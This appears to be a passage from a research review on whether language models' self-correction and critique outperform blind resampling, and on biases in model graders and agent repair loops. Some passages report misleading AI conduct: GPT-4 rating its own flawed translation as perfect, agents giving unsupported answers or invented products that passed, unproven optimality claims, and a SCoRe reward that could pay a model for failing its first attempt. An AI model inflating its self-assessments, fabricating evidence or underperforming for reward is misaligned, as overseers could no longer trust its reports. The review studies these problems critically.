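| Before training | 52.6 | 41.4 | 4.6 | 15.8 |
| Fine-tuned on wrong–right pairs | 52.4 | 54.2 | 5.4 | 3.6 |
| The same, with right–right pairs added | 55.0 | 55.0 | 0 | 0 |
| SCoRe | 60.0 | 64.4 | 5.8 | 1.4 |
| Reinforcement learning on single answers | 61.8 | 59.4 | | |

SCoRe's final score is 23.0 points higher than the untrained model's. Better first answers account for 7.4 of those points and better revision for 15.6, which is the paper's headline figure. Of the 15.6 points, 14.4 come from changing fewer right answers to wrong ones and 1.2 from correcting more wrong answers. A model that never changed its answers would have gained 11.2 points on the same measure, because the untrained model loses that many when it revises.

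Still, SCoRe fixed 29 answers and spoiled 7, whereas resampling would fix and spoil about equal numbers, so the second attempt does add something. The evidence is stronger on HumanEval, where Kumar and colleagues used Gemini 1.0 Pro. The model's first answers didn't improve with training (53.7% were correct before and 52.4% after), but its second answers rose from 56.7% to 64.6% correct. After training, its second attempts fixed 25 programs and spoiled 5.

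The gap between the two answers can also grow because the first answer is worse than it needs to be. Let r₁ and r₂ be 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Apart from the penalties for drifting, the second stage's total reward is

r₁ + r₂ + α(r₂ − r₁),

and Kumar and colleagues recommend an α above 1. With α = 2, a wrong answer followed by a right one earns 3, while two right answers earn only 2. If training credits the first attempt with the later reward, a model could profit from failing at first. This doesn't seem to have happened much on MATH, since first-answer accuracy was 60.0% with or without the bonus. The model trained only on single answers is a useful check, because it had no reason to hold back. Its first answer scored 61.8%, so SCoRe's real lead is 2.6 points, or 13 problems, for twice as many responses. Kumar and colleagues ran this check only on MATH, which leaves the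 HumanEval gain without one.

They also compared revision with parallel sampling at a budget of 32 responses per problem. A majority vote among 32 direct answers gained 7.4 points, while drawing 16 answers, revising each once and then voting gained 10.5. Revision therefore beat parallel sampling at the same budget, which it never did with Mirzaei's untrained models. However, both votes apparently used the SCoRe model. A vote among 32 answers from the model trained on single answers would show whether training for revision is worthwhile.

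### Training on mistakes and their corrections

Ye, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, controlled the training more tightly by training models from scratch on artificial word problems. Each problem defines quantities in terms of one another, such as the number of backpacks in each school, and the model has to calculate them in a workable order. The typical mistake is to start on a quantity before working out the ones it depends on. Because a program wrote the problems, it could insert this mistake into a correct solution, followed by a marker meaning "go back" and then the right step.

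Models trained on these solutions and models trained on error-free ones had the same number of training tokens and steps, and the same learning rate, which earlier work had tuned for error-free data. Since mistakes take up tokens, the models trained with mistakes were trained on fewer problems, but they still did better. The training problems needed at most 15 operations. On test problems that needed 23, accuracy rose from 78% to 94% when the program inserted a mistake before a step half of the time.

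Two kinds of resampling helped the model trained on error-free data much less than training on mistakes did. Beam search, which keeps up to 32 of the most probable partial solutions, hardly helped. The other method used a small detector that read the model's internal activity after each sentence, and the model rewrote any sentence the detector flagged. On the hardest problems in one version of the dataset, this raised accuracy from 78% to 80%, compared with 95% for training on mistakes. Ye and colleagues conclude that correcting errors is a different skill from retrying at random. That may be too strong, because the detector was right 99% of the time overall but caught only about 60% of the model's mistakes, and a perfect detector brought a much larger gain. The main comparisons also don't include majority voting.

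It is also unclear how much of the improvement came from corrections during the test. With mistakes inserted at a rate of 20%, models went back fewer than 0.3 times per problem on average, even on hard problems. Accuracy on the hardest set rose by about ten points, which could be explained by even these few corrections or by better first choices. Preventing the trained model from writing the go-back marker would separate the two effects.

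One result suggests that the improvement comes from better first choices. Ye and colleagues also trained on fake mistakes, made by inserting a later step from the correct solution, whether or not it was actually too early for that step. The best version averaged 95.5% over all the tests, compared with 91.8% for error-free training and 97.7% for the best version with real mistakes. The model may largely be learning which steps it can't take yet.

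### Spotting an error and saying how to fix it

A critic has to identify wrong answers and give the reviser useful feedback. In *Teaching Language Models to Critique via Reinforcement Learning*, Xie, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained only the critic, using a method called CTRL. Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, which wrote and revised the programs, stayed fixed, so training could not improve its first answers.

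The critic started as a copy of the same model. It first learned to imitate critiques written with access to test results, and was then trained by reinforcement learning, with a reward whenever the revised program passed its tests. The detection score below averages how well the critic identified right and wrong programs, counting both misses and false alarms. The other columns are percentages of all problems in CodeContests, a set of hard programming tasks.

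| Critic | Detection score | Passing after revision | Fixed | Spoiled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 7.9 | | |
| Untrained | 61.2 | 8.4 | 2.3 | 1.8 |
| After imitation | 68.6 | 8.4 | 3.5 | 3.0 |
| After reinforcement learning | 69.1 | 11.8 | 4.7 | 0.9 |

Imitation clearly improved the critic's detection but didn't raise the pass rate, whereas reinforcement learning raised the pass rate by 3.4 points and barely changed detection. Better detection alone therefore wasn't enough, and the content of the critiques seems to have mattered. Better detection may still explain part of the 3.4 points, because most of that gain came from breaking fewer correct programs, and an average detection score could hide an improvement in recognising those.

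Resampling can't explain the gap between the rates of answers fixed (4.7%) and spoiled (0.9%). But the critic receives the same reward whether its critique explains an error or simply describes a better program. Revisions also resembled the original programs less with the trained critic than with the untrained one, which would fit either possibility. A fair comparison would be with a program-writing model trained on the same problems and allowed several attempts. Xie and colleagues' main comparison with independent sampling is instead a simulation that assumes a critique fixes more wrong answers than a fresh attempt would.

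The trained critic also raised GPT-4o's pass rate on CodeContests from 20.6% to 23.0%. On LiveCodeBench, a set of recent programming problems, GPT-4o did better with the untrained critic (35.4%) than with the trained one (33.4%).

Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Advancing LLM Reasoning with Natural Language and Numerical Feedback*, more directly separated detecting an error from explaining it. They took training questions that a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model had failed on all four attempts and asked it to revise its solutions. The model solved only 7.1% of the questions when told just that its solution was incorrect, but 55.4% when given a step-by-step critique.

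Adding the right final answer to the verdict made no difference (6.9%), which is odd, since the model could have copied it. Perhaps it ignored the short messages. The step-by-step critiques might have contained much of the solution, particularly if GPT-4o wrote them, as it did in the main training runs. Blind resampling may also have recovered some of the 7.1%, since the test used only questions the model had already failed.

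The training method Critique-GRPO adds critiques to GRPO, a common form of reinforcement learning that compares several answers to the same question. When every answer to a question is wrong, the model revises them using critiques, and training uses some of the revisions along with the original answers. At test time the model answers without a critique or revision, so the benchmark scores measure its first answers.

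For the 7B model, the average over eight benchmarks was 42.7% with a strong version of GRPO, 44.6% with bare verdicts and 47.1% with step-by-step critiques. The bare verdict is close to a placebo, so roughly 2.5 points of the 4.4-point gain over GRPO depend on what the critiques contained. The rest could come from the extra attempts or from changes to the training formula. Zhang and colleagues also added the components one by one. Training on a revision raised the average by only 0.6 points, and choosing better revisions added 0.7. Giving more weight to words in the revisions that the model had been unlikely to write added another 3.1. The same weighting might also work on correct answers found by further sampling.

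### Reflections written for another problem

Liu, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *SRPO*, ran the closest thing to a placebo trial in this group. In their method, a model attempts a problem, learns the outcome, and writes a reflection of two to five bullet points. The same model then acts as its own teacher. The student version sees only the problem and writes an answer. The teacher version has the reflection in front of the problem, and calculates how probable it finds each token the student wrote. The reward for a token is

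log(probability with the reflection) − log(probability without it).

Training therefore favours tokens that the reflection makes more likely. The trained model answers without reflection, so this method also improves first answers. Trained this way, Qwen3-8B reached 73.3% on AIME 2024, compared with 68.0% for GRPO and 70.2% for SCoRe. The paper gives the starting score as 45.0% in one place and 60.0% in others, so the total gain is uncertain.

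For the placebo, Liu and colleagues gave the teacher a reflection that the model had written for a different problem in the same batch. They matched the lengths to within 10%, and the placebos averaged 91.8 tokens, compared with 92.4 for the real reflections. Both had the same format because the same procedure produced them. WebShop, the other benchmark in the test, is a simulated shopping site.

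| Reflection used in training | AIME 2024 | WebShop |
|---|---|---|
| For the same problem | 73.3 | 64.7 |
| For another problem | 66.5 | 55.8 |
| Same reflection, sentences reordered | 66.8 | 56.1 |
| One generic reminder to check the work | 67.8 | 57.2 |
| Only whether the attempt was right | 67.2 | 56.8 |
| None | 65.8 | 54.2 |

AIME scores were 7.5 points higher with real reflections than with no reflection, and swapping in unrelated reflections removed 6.8 of those points. On WebShop, the same swap removed 8.9 points of a 10.5-point gain. Extra text and a familiar format therefore can't account for most of the improvement. The 6.8 points on AIME amount to only about two problems, so the similar result on WebShop matters more.

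The matched reflections may have helped by revealing the answer rather than by diagnosing the failed attempt, though. Liu and colleagues' example of a matched reflection, for a triangle problem, gives the base, the height and the finished calculation of the area, 6. A teacher that reads this has the answer, much as GPT-4 did when it retried questions with a worked solution in Renze and Guven's experiment. An unrelated reflection can't leak the answer this way, so a better placebo for the diagnosis would be a hint about the same problem that left out the failed attempt.

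The paper's main worked example also makes a weak case for reflection. The question is how many whole ice cubes remain in a frying pan, and the right answer is zero, presumably because they melt. The model had answered 20. The reflection prompt included the correct option and an instruction not to reveal it. The reflection still reaches a total of 20 and advises assuming that the cubes stay in the pan unless the question says otherwise.

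Two other results are hard to explain. Reordering a few sentences preserves nearly all of their information, yet it removed almost as much of the gain as using the wrong reflection. With no reflection, the teacher and the student are the same model reading the same prompt, so the reward for every token should be about zero and the model should stay near its starting score. It instead scored 65.8%, above either reported starting score, so something else must have contributed. The comparison between matched and mismatched reflections is safer, because only the choice of reflection differs.

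Liu and colleagues also let the trained model revise its answers at test time. Three rounds of revision raised its AIME score to 78.5%, a gain of between one and two problems. They did not compare this with voting or blind resampling using the same amount of compute.

### Which controls each study had

| Study | Equal training computation | Equal inference budget | Model trained without revision but allowed to resample |
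|---|---|---|---|
| Kumar and colleagues | Roughly, in samples and updates | Yes, in the votes with 32 responses | No, the model trained on single answers didn't vote |
| Ye and colleagues | Yes, in tokens and steps | Nearly, in the main comparison | Partly, through beam search and rewritten sentences |
| Xie and colleagues | No | Only between critics, in rounds | No |
| Zhang and colleagues | No, critiques and revisions were extra | Yes, in attempts | Yes, with up to 256 attempts |
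| Liu and colleagues | No, SRPO used about a quarter of GRPO's | Yes, against GRPO | No, the GRPO model revised but didn't vote |

Unequal training computation is less likely to explain the gains in two of these cases. SRPO beat GRPO with less computation, and Zhang and colleagues found that their 7B model stopped improving under GRPO even with longer training or eight times as many questions. In their resampling test, which counted a problem as solved if any attempt was right, Qwen3-8B trained with its own critiques beat the GRPO model at every number of attempts tested. Neither model revised its answers in that test, so the result supports using critiques in training but doesn't show whether the model can correct itself.

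## Whether the grader knows which answer was revised

The training studies scored answers with an answer key or a test suite. An essay, a summary or a reply in a conversation can be good in too many ways for a key to list, so researchers ask people or, more cheaply, another language model to grade it. The grader usually gives each answer a mark or picks the better of two.

Grading can make revision look better than it is. Length and order can matter, as can the two biases mentioned in the first section, graders' expectations and models' preference for their own output. Revised answers are often longer, because critiques tend to ask for missing detail, and some graders prefer longer text. If nobody shuffles the answers, the draft comes first and the revision second, so a grader who tends to pick the second answer will favour the revision. Giving blind resampling the same budget doesn't remove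 any of these effects.

### Medical assessors who know the treatment

The best evidence on expectation comes from medicine. *Observer bias in randomised clinical trials with binary outcomes* (Hróbjartsson, Thomsen and colleagues, 2012) collected 21 trials in which blinded and unblinded assessors judged the same outcome. Most of the outcomes required judgement, such as whether a wound had healed.

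Each treatment effect was measured as an odds ratio, which is the treated group's odds of failure divided by the control group's, so a lower ratio favours the treatment. The odds of failure are the number of failures divided by the number of successes. The unblinded assessors' odds ratios were on average 0.64 times the blinded assessors' (95% interval 0.43 to 0.96). Suppose blinded assessors record 50 failures among 100 control patients and 44 among 100 treated patients. A bias of this size is equivalent to recording about 33 failures in the treated group instead of 44.

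Changing the verdict on a median of 3% of patients per trial would have been enough to remove the bias. The two kinds of assessor agreed on a median of 78% of patients, so good agreement between graders doesn't rule out a bias that matters.

In *Impact of blinding on estimated treatment effects in randomised clinical trials* (the MetaBLIND study), Moustgaard, Clayton and colleagues (2020) found no average difference in estimated effects between trials that used blinding and trials that didn't. The trials came from 142 meta-analyses, each of which pools trials on one medical question. The comparison for blinding of outcome assessors covered 397 trials, and the ratio between the two groups' estimated effects was 1.01 (0.86 to 1.18).

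MetaBLIND compared different trials, which can differ in more than blinding. Moustgaard and colleagues point out that trials run under everyday conditions may be less likely to use blinding and may also show smaller benefits, which could hide a bias. Having two assessors judge the same patients avoids this problem, but few trials do this, and those that do may not be typical.

Pitre, Kirsh and colleagues (2023), in *The impact of blinding on trial results*, pooled both kinds of evidence on outcome assessors. The ratio was 0.86 for comparisons within trials and 0.82 for comparisons between trials. It was 1.04 after adjustment for other features of the trials, but that figure comes from a single study with the same number of meta-analyses and trials as MetaBLIND, so it is probably MetaBLIND's own result. For outcomes measured on a scale, which are closer to a grader's marks, one within-trial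 study found that unblinded assessors made treatments look better by about 0.2 standard deviations.

The disagreement is a reason to measure the bias on the same answers rather than by comparing studies that blinded their graders with studies that didn't. This is easier with a model than with a doctor, because a model can grade an answer with its label and then again in a new conversation without it. There is also no standard correction to apply. Across the 21 trials collected by Hróbjartsson and colleagues, the ratio ranged from 0.02 to 14.4, and they thought the bias had probably run in the opposite direction in one trial.

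### Showing the grader the revision history

Ye, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Justice or Prejudice?*, tested for what they call refinement-aware bias, in which a model grader scores a revised answer differently when it can see that the answer was revised. A model answered 500 questions on common sense, general knowledge and popular misconceptions, then polished each answer. It then graded each polished answer, once seeing only the answer and once also seeing the conversation that had produced it. The table gives the average scores, apparently out of ten.

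| Grader | Revised answer alone | With its history | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT (GPT-3.5) | 5.23 | 4.94 | −0.29 |
| GPT-4-Turbo | 8.31 | 8.45 | +0.14 |
| GPT-4o | 7.44 | 7.20 | −0.24 |
| GLM-4 | 7.64 | 7.73 | +0.09 |
| Claude 3.5 | 7.51 | 7.68 | +0.17 |
| Qwen2 | 7.29 | 7.39 | +0.10 |

Ye and colleagues say the grader consistently scores refined answers higher, but showing the revision history raised scores for only four of the six graders, and the average change is almost exactly zero. This is easy to miss because their summary measure of the bias ignores its direction. The graders' outputs were also partly random, so some of the smaller changes may be noise.

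The paper's worked example asks where a man who has to dig a well might live. GPT-4o scored the original answer 6, the polished answer 7, and the polished answer with its history 8. On average, though, GPT-4o scored answers lower when their history was included, so the example isn't typical even of that model.

Besides labeling the revised answer, the history includes the weaker first answer and the request to improve it. A grader might reward the revision for being better than the draft, or mark it down for adding so little. The experiment therefore measures the effect of seeing the whole conversation, and the grader's expectations may account for only a small part of that effect.

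### Showing the grader a low earlier score

*Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems* (Kapetanovic, Altwlkany and colleagues, 2026) reports a later test that comes closer to isolating the label's effect. GPT-5.2 wrote 20 texts meant to be competent but not exceptional, five each in summarisation, code review, creative writing and factual question answering. Eight other models graded the texts from 0 to 5, with 4 as the threshold for acceptance.

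Each model graded the same texts under three conditions. In the first, the model saw no history. In the second, a note described the text as a revision. In the third, the note also gave an attempt number and an earlier score, which the researchers had drawn at random from between 0 and 3.99. Each model graded each text 100 times per condition at each of four temperatures. Of the 192,000 attempted evaluations, 185,271 produced a usable score.

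The table shows how the grades in the third condition differed from those with no history.

| Grader | Change in score | 95% interval | Change in acceptance rate (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | −0.71 | −1.14 to −0.25 | −22.3 |
| GPT-4.1 | −0.41 | −0.46 to −0.36 | −14.4 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | −0.27 | −0.33 to −0.22 | −4.4 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | −0.25 | −0.30 to −0.21 | −3.1 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | −0.23 | −0.32 to −0.15 | −8.9 |
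| Gemma 2 9B | −0.07 | −0.13 to −0.00 | −5.7 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | −0.03 | −0.05 to −0.00 | +0.1 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | −0.01 | −0.05 to +0.04 | +4.2 |

Seven of the eight graders gave lower scores, although for two of them the drop was tiny. The effect was much weaker for code review (−0.05 on average) than for the other three kinds of text (about −0.3). The large number of evaluations makes each text's average precise, but the study has only 20 texts, and the intervals reflect that.

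The third condition added an attempt number as well as a score, so the design can't show that the score alone caused the drop. In one creative-writing case, GPT-4.1 gave the text an average of 5.00 with no history, 4.80 when the note called it a revision, and 4.36 when the note included an earlier score. Whether that score was 1.0 or 3.9 made almost no difference. On a summarisation text, however, higher earlier scores led to higher grades.

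Kapetanovic and colleagues tried two remedies with GPT-4.1 on that summarisation text. One was an instruction to analyse each criterion step by step, and the other was a warning to disregard earlier scores and revision notes.

| Instruction | No history | Low earlier score | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 4.25 | 3.82 | −0.43 |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 4.46 | 3.83 | −0.63 |
| Warning | 4.50 | 4.04 | −0.46 |

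Neither instruction removed the effect. The warning raised the grade when the text came with the low earlier score, but it raised the grade slightly more when the text came with no history. Both instructions changed how generously GPT-4.1 marked the text, so a researcher who tested them only on answers with a history would have thought the warning fixed about half of the problem.

The warning worked better on another task, in which GPT-4.1 sorted marketing messages into three categories and was scored against human labels. On 219 messages, a note showing a wrong earlier label reduced GPT-4.1's accuracy from 76.3% to 68.5%. With the warning, accuracy was 74.4% both with and without the note. With step-by-step reasoning, the note still reduced accuracy, from 68.0% to 62.6%.

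On 222 other messages, which an older classifier had got wrong, GPT-4.1 corrected 48 when given no history, 51 when told only that this was a revision, and 25 when shown the older classifier's label. Mentioning the revision seems to have had little effect here, while showing the earlier label roughly halved the number of corrections.

*The Judge Can Debias Itself* (2026) instead has a model analyse the grader's possible biases before the grader reconsiders its verdict. The prompt for reconsidering also contains that earlier verdict, the kind of information that skewed GPT-4.1's judgements. The method is itself a self-correction loop, so a fair test would compare it with a second grading that leaves out both the analysis and the earlier verdict.

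Showing a grader the draft's low score can hide a real gain from revision, although researchers usually worry that an unblinded grader will exaggerate the gain. Suppose a draft deserves 3.5 and its revision deserves 4.0. If GPT-4.1 sees the draft's score beside the revision and marks the revision down by its average of 0.41, the revision gets about 3.6, and most of the gain disappears. A loop that accepts answers at 4.0 would then send a good revision back for another round, which uses more compute and gives the model another chance to make the answer worse.

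### Models that grade their own revisions

In many refinement loops, the model that wrote the answer also judges whether the revision is better. *Pride and Prejudice* (Xu, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) studied how those judgements change over ten rounds. This appears to be the test of six models mentioned in the first section. The paper defines self-bias as the average difference between the model's score for its own output and the output's true quality.

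The main task was to translate sentences from Yoruba, Javanese, Armenian and Igbo into English. Each model scored its own translation by marking errors, taking off one point for a minor error and five for a major one, down to a minimum of −25. It then revised the translation and kept the revision only if it gave the revision a higher score. The researchers estimated true quality with BLEURT, an automatic measure that compares a translation with a reference translation.

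GPT-4 and Gemini scored their own translations higher over the ten rounds, but the translations' BLEURT scores didn't improve. One graduate student also marked 50 of each of three models' Yoruba translations, before and after refinement, and found no measurable improvement. Measured against the student's marks, self-bias rose from 8.1 to 14.6 points for GPT-4, from 9.6 to 17.6 for Gemini, and from 19.6 to 21.9 for GPT-3.5.

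One of the sentences was about four-month-old mice that used to be diabetic and no longer are. GPT-4's translation described four rats without diabetes that have developed diabetes. Two revisions changed the opening word and replaced "added" with "clarified" and then "elaborated", but kept these mistakes. The human score went from −11 to −12 and back to −11, while GPT-4's own score rose from −11 to −10 and then to 0, the mark for a perfect translation.

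A lenient grader would overrate everyone's writing, so a model that overrates its own doesn't necessarily favour it. The growth in overrating over ten rounds may also come partly from the rule for keeping revisions. If the model's scores contain random error, keeping the highest-scoring version will select lucky scores as well as good translations. If the errors are independent with a standard deviation of four points, the best score among 11 equally good versions would be about six points too high on average, close to GPT-4's increase. This is regression to the mean again, and having the model score the final translation afresh would show how much of the increase remains.

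Self-bias also grew when the output improved. When asked to write a text that includes about 30 listed words, GPT-3.5 used every word in about 2% of its first attempts and about 20% by the fifth round, but its own estimate of its progress rose much faster. Across the study, larger models and accurate outside feedback reduced the bias.

Ye and colleagues compared the scores models gave their own answers with the scores other models gave the same answers. The graders weren't told who had written them. Qwen2 gave its own answers 7.64, while the others gave them 6.58, but ChatGPT rated its own answers lower than the others did. This comparison doesn't separate a model's preference for its own answers from a general tendency to grade leniently.

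The bias seems to depend on the task. *Self-Preference Is Weak or Absent in Verifiable Instruction-Following Revision* (2026) tested whether four models were less willing than a fresh model to accept a fix to their own draft when a program had verified the fix as correct, and found that any such reluctance was weak or absent. According to the paper, the clearest evidence of self-preference comes from the scoring of free-form text, where researchers have no answer key.

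### How to blind a grader

The first step is to remove any sign that an answer is a revision, including earlier scores, attempt numbers, apologies and remarks about what has changed. GPT-3.5's revised gift-bag answer, for example, opened by admitting a mistake, which no first draft would do. A fixed rule applied equally to drafts and revisions is safer than asking a model to tidy the text, because the model might also improve it.

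Tone can affect a grader's verdict even when it doesn't reveal which answer was revised. When Ye and colleagues rewrote the better of two answers in a sad tone, five of the six graders changed their verdict on about two-thirds or more of the pairs. An apology is much milder, but there is no reason to leave it in the revised answer.

Reversing the order of two answers changed the verdict on 17% of pairs for Claude 3.5 and 43% for ChatGPT in the same study. Repeating the comparison without reversing the order changed 8% to 14% of verdicts, depending on the grader. Randomising the order stops the order effect from favouring revision. A grader that always picked the second answer would prefer the revision every time if it always came second, but only half the time if the order were random. Better still, researchers can have the grader compare each pair in both orders and count disagreements as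 ties.

Ye and colleagues also lengthened the worse of two answers without adding content. This changed between 2% and 12% of verdicts, compared with at most 3% when the graders repeated the original comparison. Some models tended to choose the longer answer and others tended to reject it. In *Evaluating and Mitigating LLM-as-a-judge Bias in Communication Systems* (2025), wordiness had little effect on scores when graders followed a detailed rubric, so the effect of length depends on the grader and its instructions.

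Giving drafts and revisions the same length limit is a simple control. Comparing only pairs of similar length is another, but it can remove part of a real improvement, since a revised summary may be longer because it adds a fact the draft missed. Reporting the result with and without this restriction shows how much of the gain depends on length.

The grader should be a different model from the one that wrote and revised the answers, preferably from a different developer. Hiding the author's name isn't enough, because a model may favour text in a familiar style. *Beyond the Surface* (2025) treats response style and the data used in the later stages of training as the two factors to adjust to reduce self-preference. A separate grader may still have its own biases, so agreement between two unrelated graders is more convincing than a high score from one.

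**Asking graders to guess.** Once they finish scoring, graders can guess whether each answer was a draft or a revision. Medical researchers summarise such guesses with the Bang blinding index, which is roughly the share of correct guesses minus the share of incorrect ones, calculated separately for each group. Random guessing would give an index of about 0, and 1 means that every guess was right. In *Is blinding in studies of manual soft tissue mobilisation of the back possible?*, a trial with Swiss graduate students, the outcome assessors' index was 0.09 for the treated group and −0.10 for the control group, both compatible with chance.

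Calculating the index separately for revisions and drafts shows whether graders can tell them apart. If graders guess "revision" for 60 of 100 revisions, the index for revisions is 0.2. If they also guess "revision" for 60 of 100 drafts, the index for drafts is −0.2, and the graders are inclined to say "revision" whichever answer they see.

Graders may guess correctly because the revisions are obviously better, so a high blinding index doesn't always mean that the blinding failed. Asking graders why they made each guess helps to separate these cases. A grader who mentions an apology has seen a trace of the revision process that the researcher should have removed, while one who mentions a clearer argument may have recognised a real improvement.

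## Repair and retry in multi-step agents

A language model working as an agent takes a series of steps, such as opening a web page or editing a file, and reads the result of each before choosing the next. A program can often check the outcome, so grading is easier than it is for essays, but it is harder to work out why a second attempt succeeded.

Suppose an agent has to total the refunds on a customer's cancelled orders, and at the sixth step it overlooks a shipping fee. It then starts over with a critique and gets the right total. The critique may have helped it notice the fee. But a rerun resamples the earlier steps as well as the one that failed, so the agent may also have opened a different page at the second step, one that included shipping, and never reached the point where the first run went wrong.

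Websites and tools can also change between runs. In *Repair or Resample?*, Luan, Yu and colleagues (2026) describe a run in which Wikipedia answered a request normally. When they later continued the same run from a recording, Wikipedia refused because it had received too many requests.

### Replay with a fixed history

Luan and colleagues built a recorder that stores every reply an agent receives from the model and its tools. To replay a run, they restart the agent and answer its requests from the recording, after checking that each request matches the original. The recording stops at a chosen step, where the researchers can add a repair message, and the rest of the run is live. Two replays that differ only in the message therefore have the same history up to that step. The recording can't restore changes to the outside world. If the agent had already placed an order, replaying the shop's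 confirmation doesn't place it again.

Three multi-agent systems (AG2, CrewAI and Magentic-One), whose model-driven agents divide up the work, each attempted the same 200 web tasks once. All three used DeepSeek-V4-Flash at temperature zero. Of the 600 runs, 536 failed, and human annotators marked the step where each failed run went wrong.

A plain rerun reproduced the same failure 67.97% of the time, and all three reruns did so in 41.42% of cases. Replaying the history up to the marked step raised these rates to 80.78% and 52.43%. The rate for individual reruns rose by about 10 points when the replay covered only two or three recorded events, as it did in 71% of cases, and by about 26 points when it covered nine or more. A language model judged whether two failures were the same. It made some mistakes, but a manual check suggests there were too few to explain the gap.

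So reruns often avoid the original error without any repair. But they seldom succeed, so most that avoid it must fail in some other way.

### Reruns, reflection and a critic

The table shows how many of the 536 failures each method repaired. The first three methods restarted the task up to three times, stopping at the first success. The other three replayed the run up to a particular step and continued from there once.

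| Method | What the agent received | Repaired |
|---|---|---|
| Plain rerun | The task and a note that an earlier attempt had failed or was uncertain | 6.90% |
| Self-reflection | Its failed final answer and a request to reflect on it | 4.29% |
| Critic | Its failed final answer and a critic's message | 3.73% |
| Last step | The history and a generic message | 1.31% |
| Random step | The history and a generic message | 3.73% |
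| Suspected step | The history and a message describing the symptom | 20.15% |

Reflection and the critic both did slightly worse than a plain rerun, though the differences could be due to chance. The critic always sent the same fixed message, which told the agent to verify its assumptions, check its evidence and correct unsupported claims. No model read the failed answer to produce that message, so this arm is closer to placebo feedback than to a critique. In the reflection arm, the agent saw its final answer but none of the steps behind it, so it had little evidence of what went wrong. The experiment is good evidence that generic advice helps no more than a rerun, but it hardly tests criticism informed by the failed attempt.

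The plain reruns did about as well as chance predicts. Luan and colleagues reran 54 successful runs three times each, and 85 of the 162 reruns failed. At that rate, rerunning all 64 original successes once would lose about 34 of them. If reruns were independent draws, rerunning the failures once would gain about as many successes, and rerunning them up to three times actually gained 37.

Some of those successes were not repairs. One task asked how often it had snowed in Chicago on New Year's Eve from 2014 to 2023, but the web pages the agent could read didn't contain the data. In the reflection and critic arms, the agent replied that it couldn't determine the rate. In the plain rerun, it answered 30% and said it was relying on general historical patterns. The benchmark marked that answer correct.

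### What the step-level method knew

Intervening at a suspected step repaired 108 failures, nearly three times as many as the reruns, and it repaired more on all three systems. But it also gave the agent information that the reruns lacked. Hand-written rules checked each completed step for four symptoms: breaking a stated requirement, repeating an action without progress, carrying on after an unresolved error, and claiming something that the agent's actions didn't support. A language model then confirmed or rejected each symptom. At the first step with a high enough score, the agent received a message naming the step, the symptom and the evidence for it.

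The human annotations supplied none of this and determined the replay point only in the reproduction test. The researchers withheld the correct answers and the benchmark's verdicts from the model that confirmed the symptoms. But people wrote the rules, and some are very specific, such as one for web addresses that begin with "view-source:". Luan and colleagues report repair results only for these 536 failures. If they wrote the rules after seeing similar failures, the method may do worse elsewhere.

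Replay alone can't explain the gain, because the random-step and last-step controls had the same single opportunity and repaired very little. But these controls differed from the suspected-step method in both the choice of step and the content of the message, and Luan and colleagues acknowledge that they can't separate the two effects. Resuming from the suspected step with the generic message would show how much of the gain came from choosing a good place to resume. Giving the symptom message to an agent that starts again from the beginning would show whether the fixed history helped.

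A better first prompt might also have prevented some of the failures. In one CrewAI run, the agent invented two products, "Product A" and "Product B", then said it would need to browse the shop's administration page to get the actual data. The prompts for the reruns asked only for the final answer and a short note on what evidence would be needed, and the original run seems to have followed a similar instruction. Telling the agent that it had gathered no evidence would help, but so might telling it at the start to browse before answering. No critique could have fixed some other failures. In one refund task, the shop's address was an unfilled placeholder, so the agent could not open the site.

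The suspected-step method made one intervention against three reruns, but it may not have used less compute. The logs list 1,328 model calls for the method and 1,021 for the reruns, though the rerun figure is probably too low because it works out to less than one call per attempt. The researchers also did not test the method on successful runs, where a false alarm could turn a right answer into a wrong one.

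### Feedback that names the defect

A test with much stronger models also found that specific feedback helps. *DecompGym* (Cheng, Ye and colleagues, 2026) had 12 GPT, Claude and Gemini models write programs for 81 optimisation problems, such as deciding where to open depots. Each program had to use a prescribed algorithm and come within 1% of the best possible result. GPT-6 Astra read the code to check that it used that algorithm.

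After a failure, one arm started again from the original task. The other arm added a reflection step, in which the same model diagnosed the failure from the program, its output and any comments from the judge. The next attempt then received the old program and the model's advice. Both arms shared the same 972 first attempts, of which 119 failed. A single retry fixed 94 of these with reflection and 67 without. By the tenth attempt the totals were 117 and 110, so reflection mostly made recovery faster.

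Much of reflection's early lead came from one model, Claude Sonnet 5, and one rule, that a program may call its solution optimal only if it has proved that it is. Sonnet 5 committed 92 of the 96 violations. On a problem about cutting stock material into pieces, it made the same unsupported claim in all ten of its fresh attempts. With reflection, its second attempt found the same 87-piece solution but claimed optimality only after checking the proof. Resampling is unlikely to fix a mistake that a model makes nearly every time. If the benchmark had ignored these violations, reflection's lead after one retry would have been 8 problems instead of 27.

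The first prompt already included the rule, so reflection didn't supply a missing requirement, but the judge's comments identified where the program had broken it. After the judge rejected a program, the next attempt with reflection succeeded in 41 of 44 cases. When the only problem was that the result wasn't good enough, the feedback gave no further detail, and the next attempt succeeded in 25 of 64 cases. One kind of failure may be easier to fix than the other, but the contrast suggests that the judge's information mattered more than the reflection. An arm that received the judge's comments without the old program or the written diagnosis would test this directly.

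### Why repair curves flatten

Many programming tools have a built-in repair loop with a fixed limit on rounds. Kiecker, Reichmann and colleagues (2026), in *Is Three the Magic Number?*, ran four such tools and a simple chat-style loop for up to ten repairs, using three low-cost models. Most of the achievable gain came in the first three or four repairs. This helps in choosing a limit, but blind resampling would produce the same pattern of diminishing gains.

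In the earlier 100-question example, drawing new answers only for the questions still wrong adds 13.8, 6.5, 4.1 and 2.9 correct answers on the second to fifth attempts. The gains shrink because the easier questions drop out first. Kiecker and colleagues did not measure how much each fresh attempt would add, so their results can't be used to tell how much the repairs added.

Their largest jump in completion rate has a simpler explanation: the model had no information about what the tests required until the first repair. The tool OpenCodeInterpreter ran in two versions. In one, the first prompt included the tests, and the first repair raised the completion rate by 4.6% of its previous value. In the other, the tests' output appeared only after the first attempt had failed, and the first repair raised the rate by 871%.

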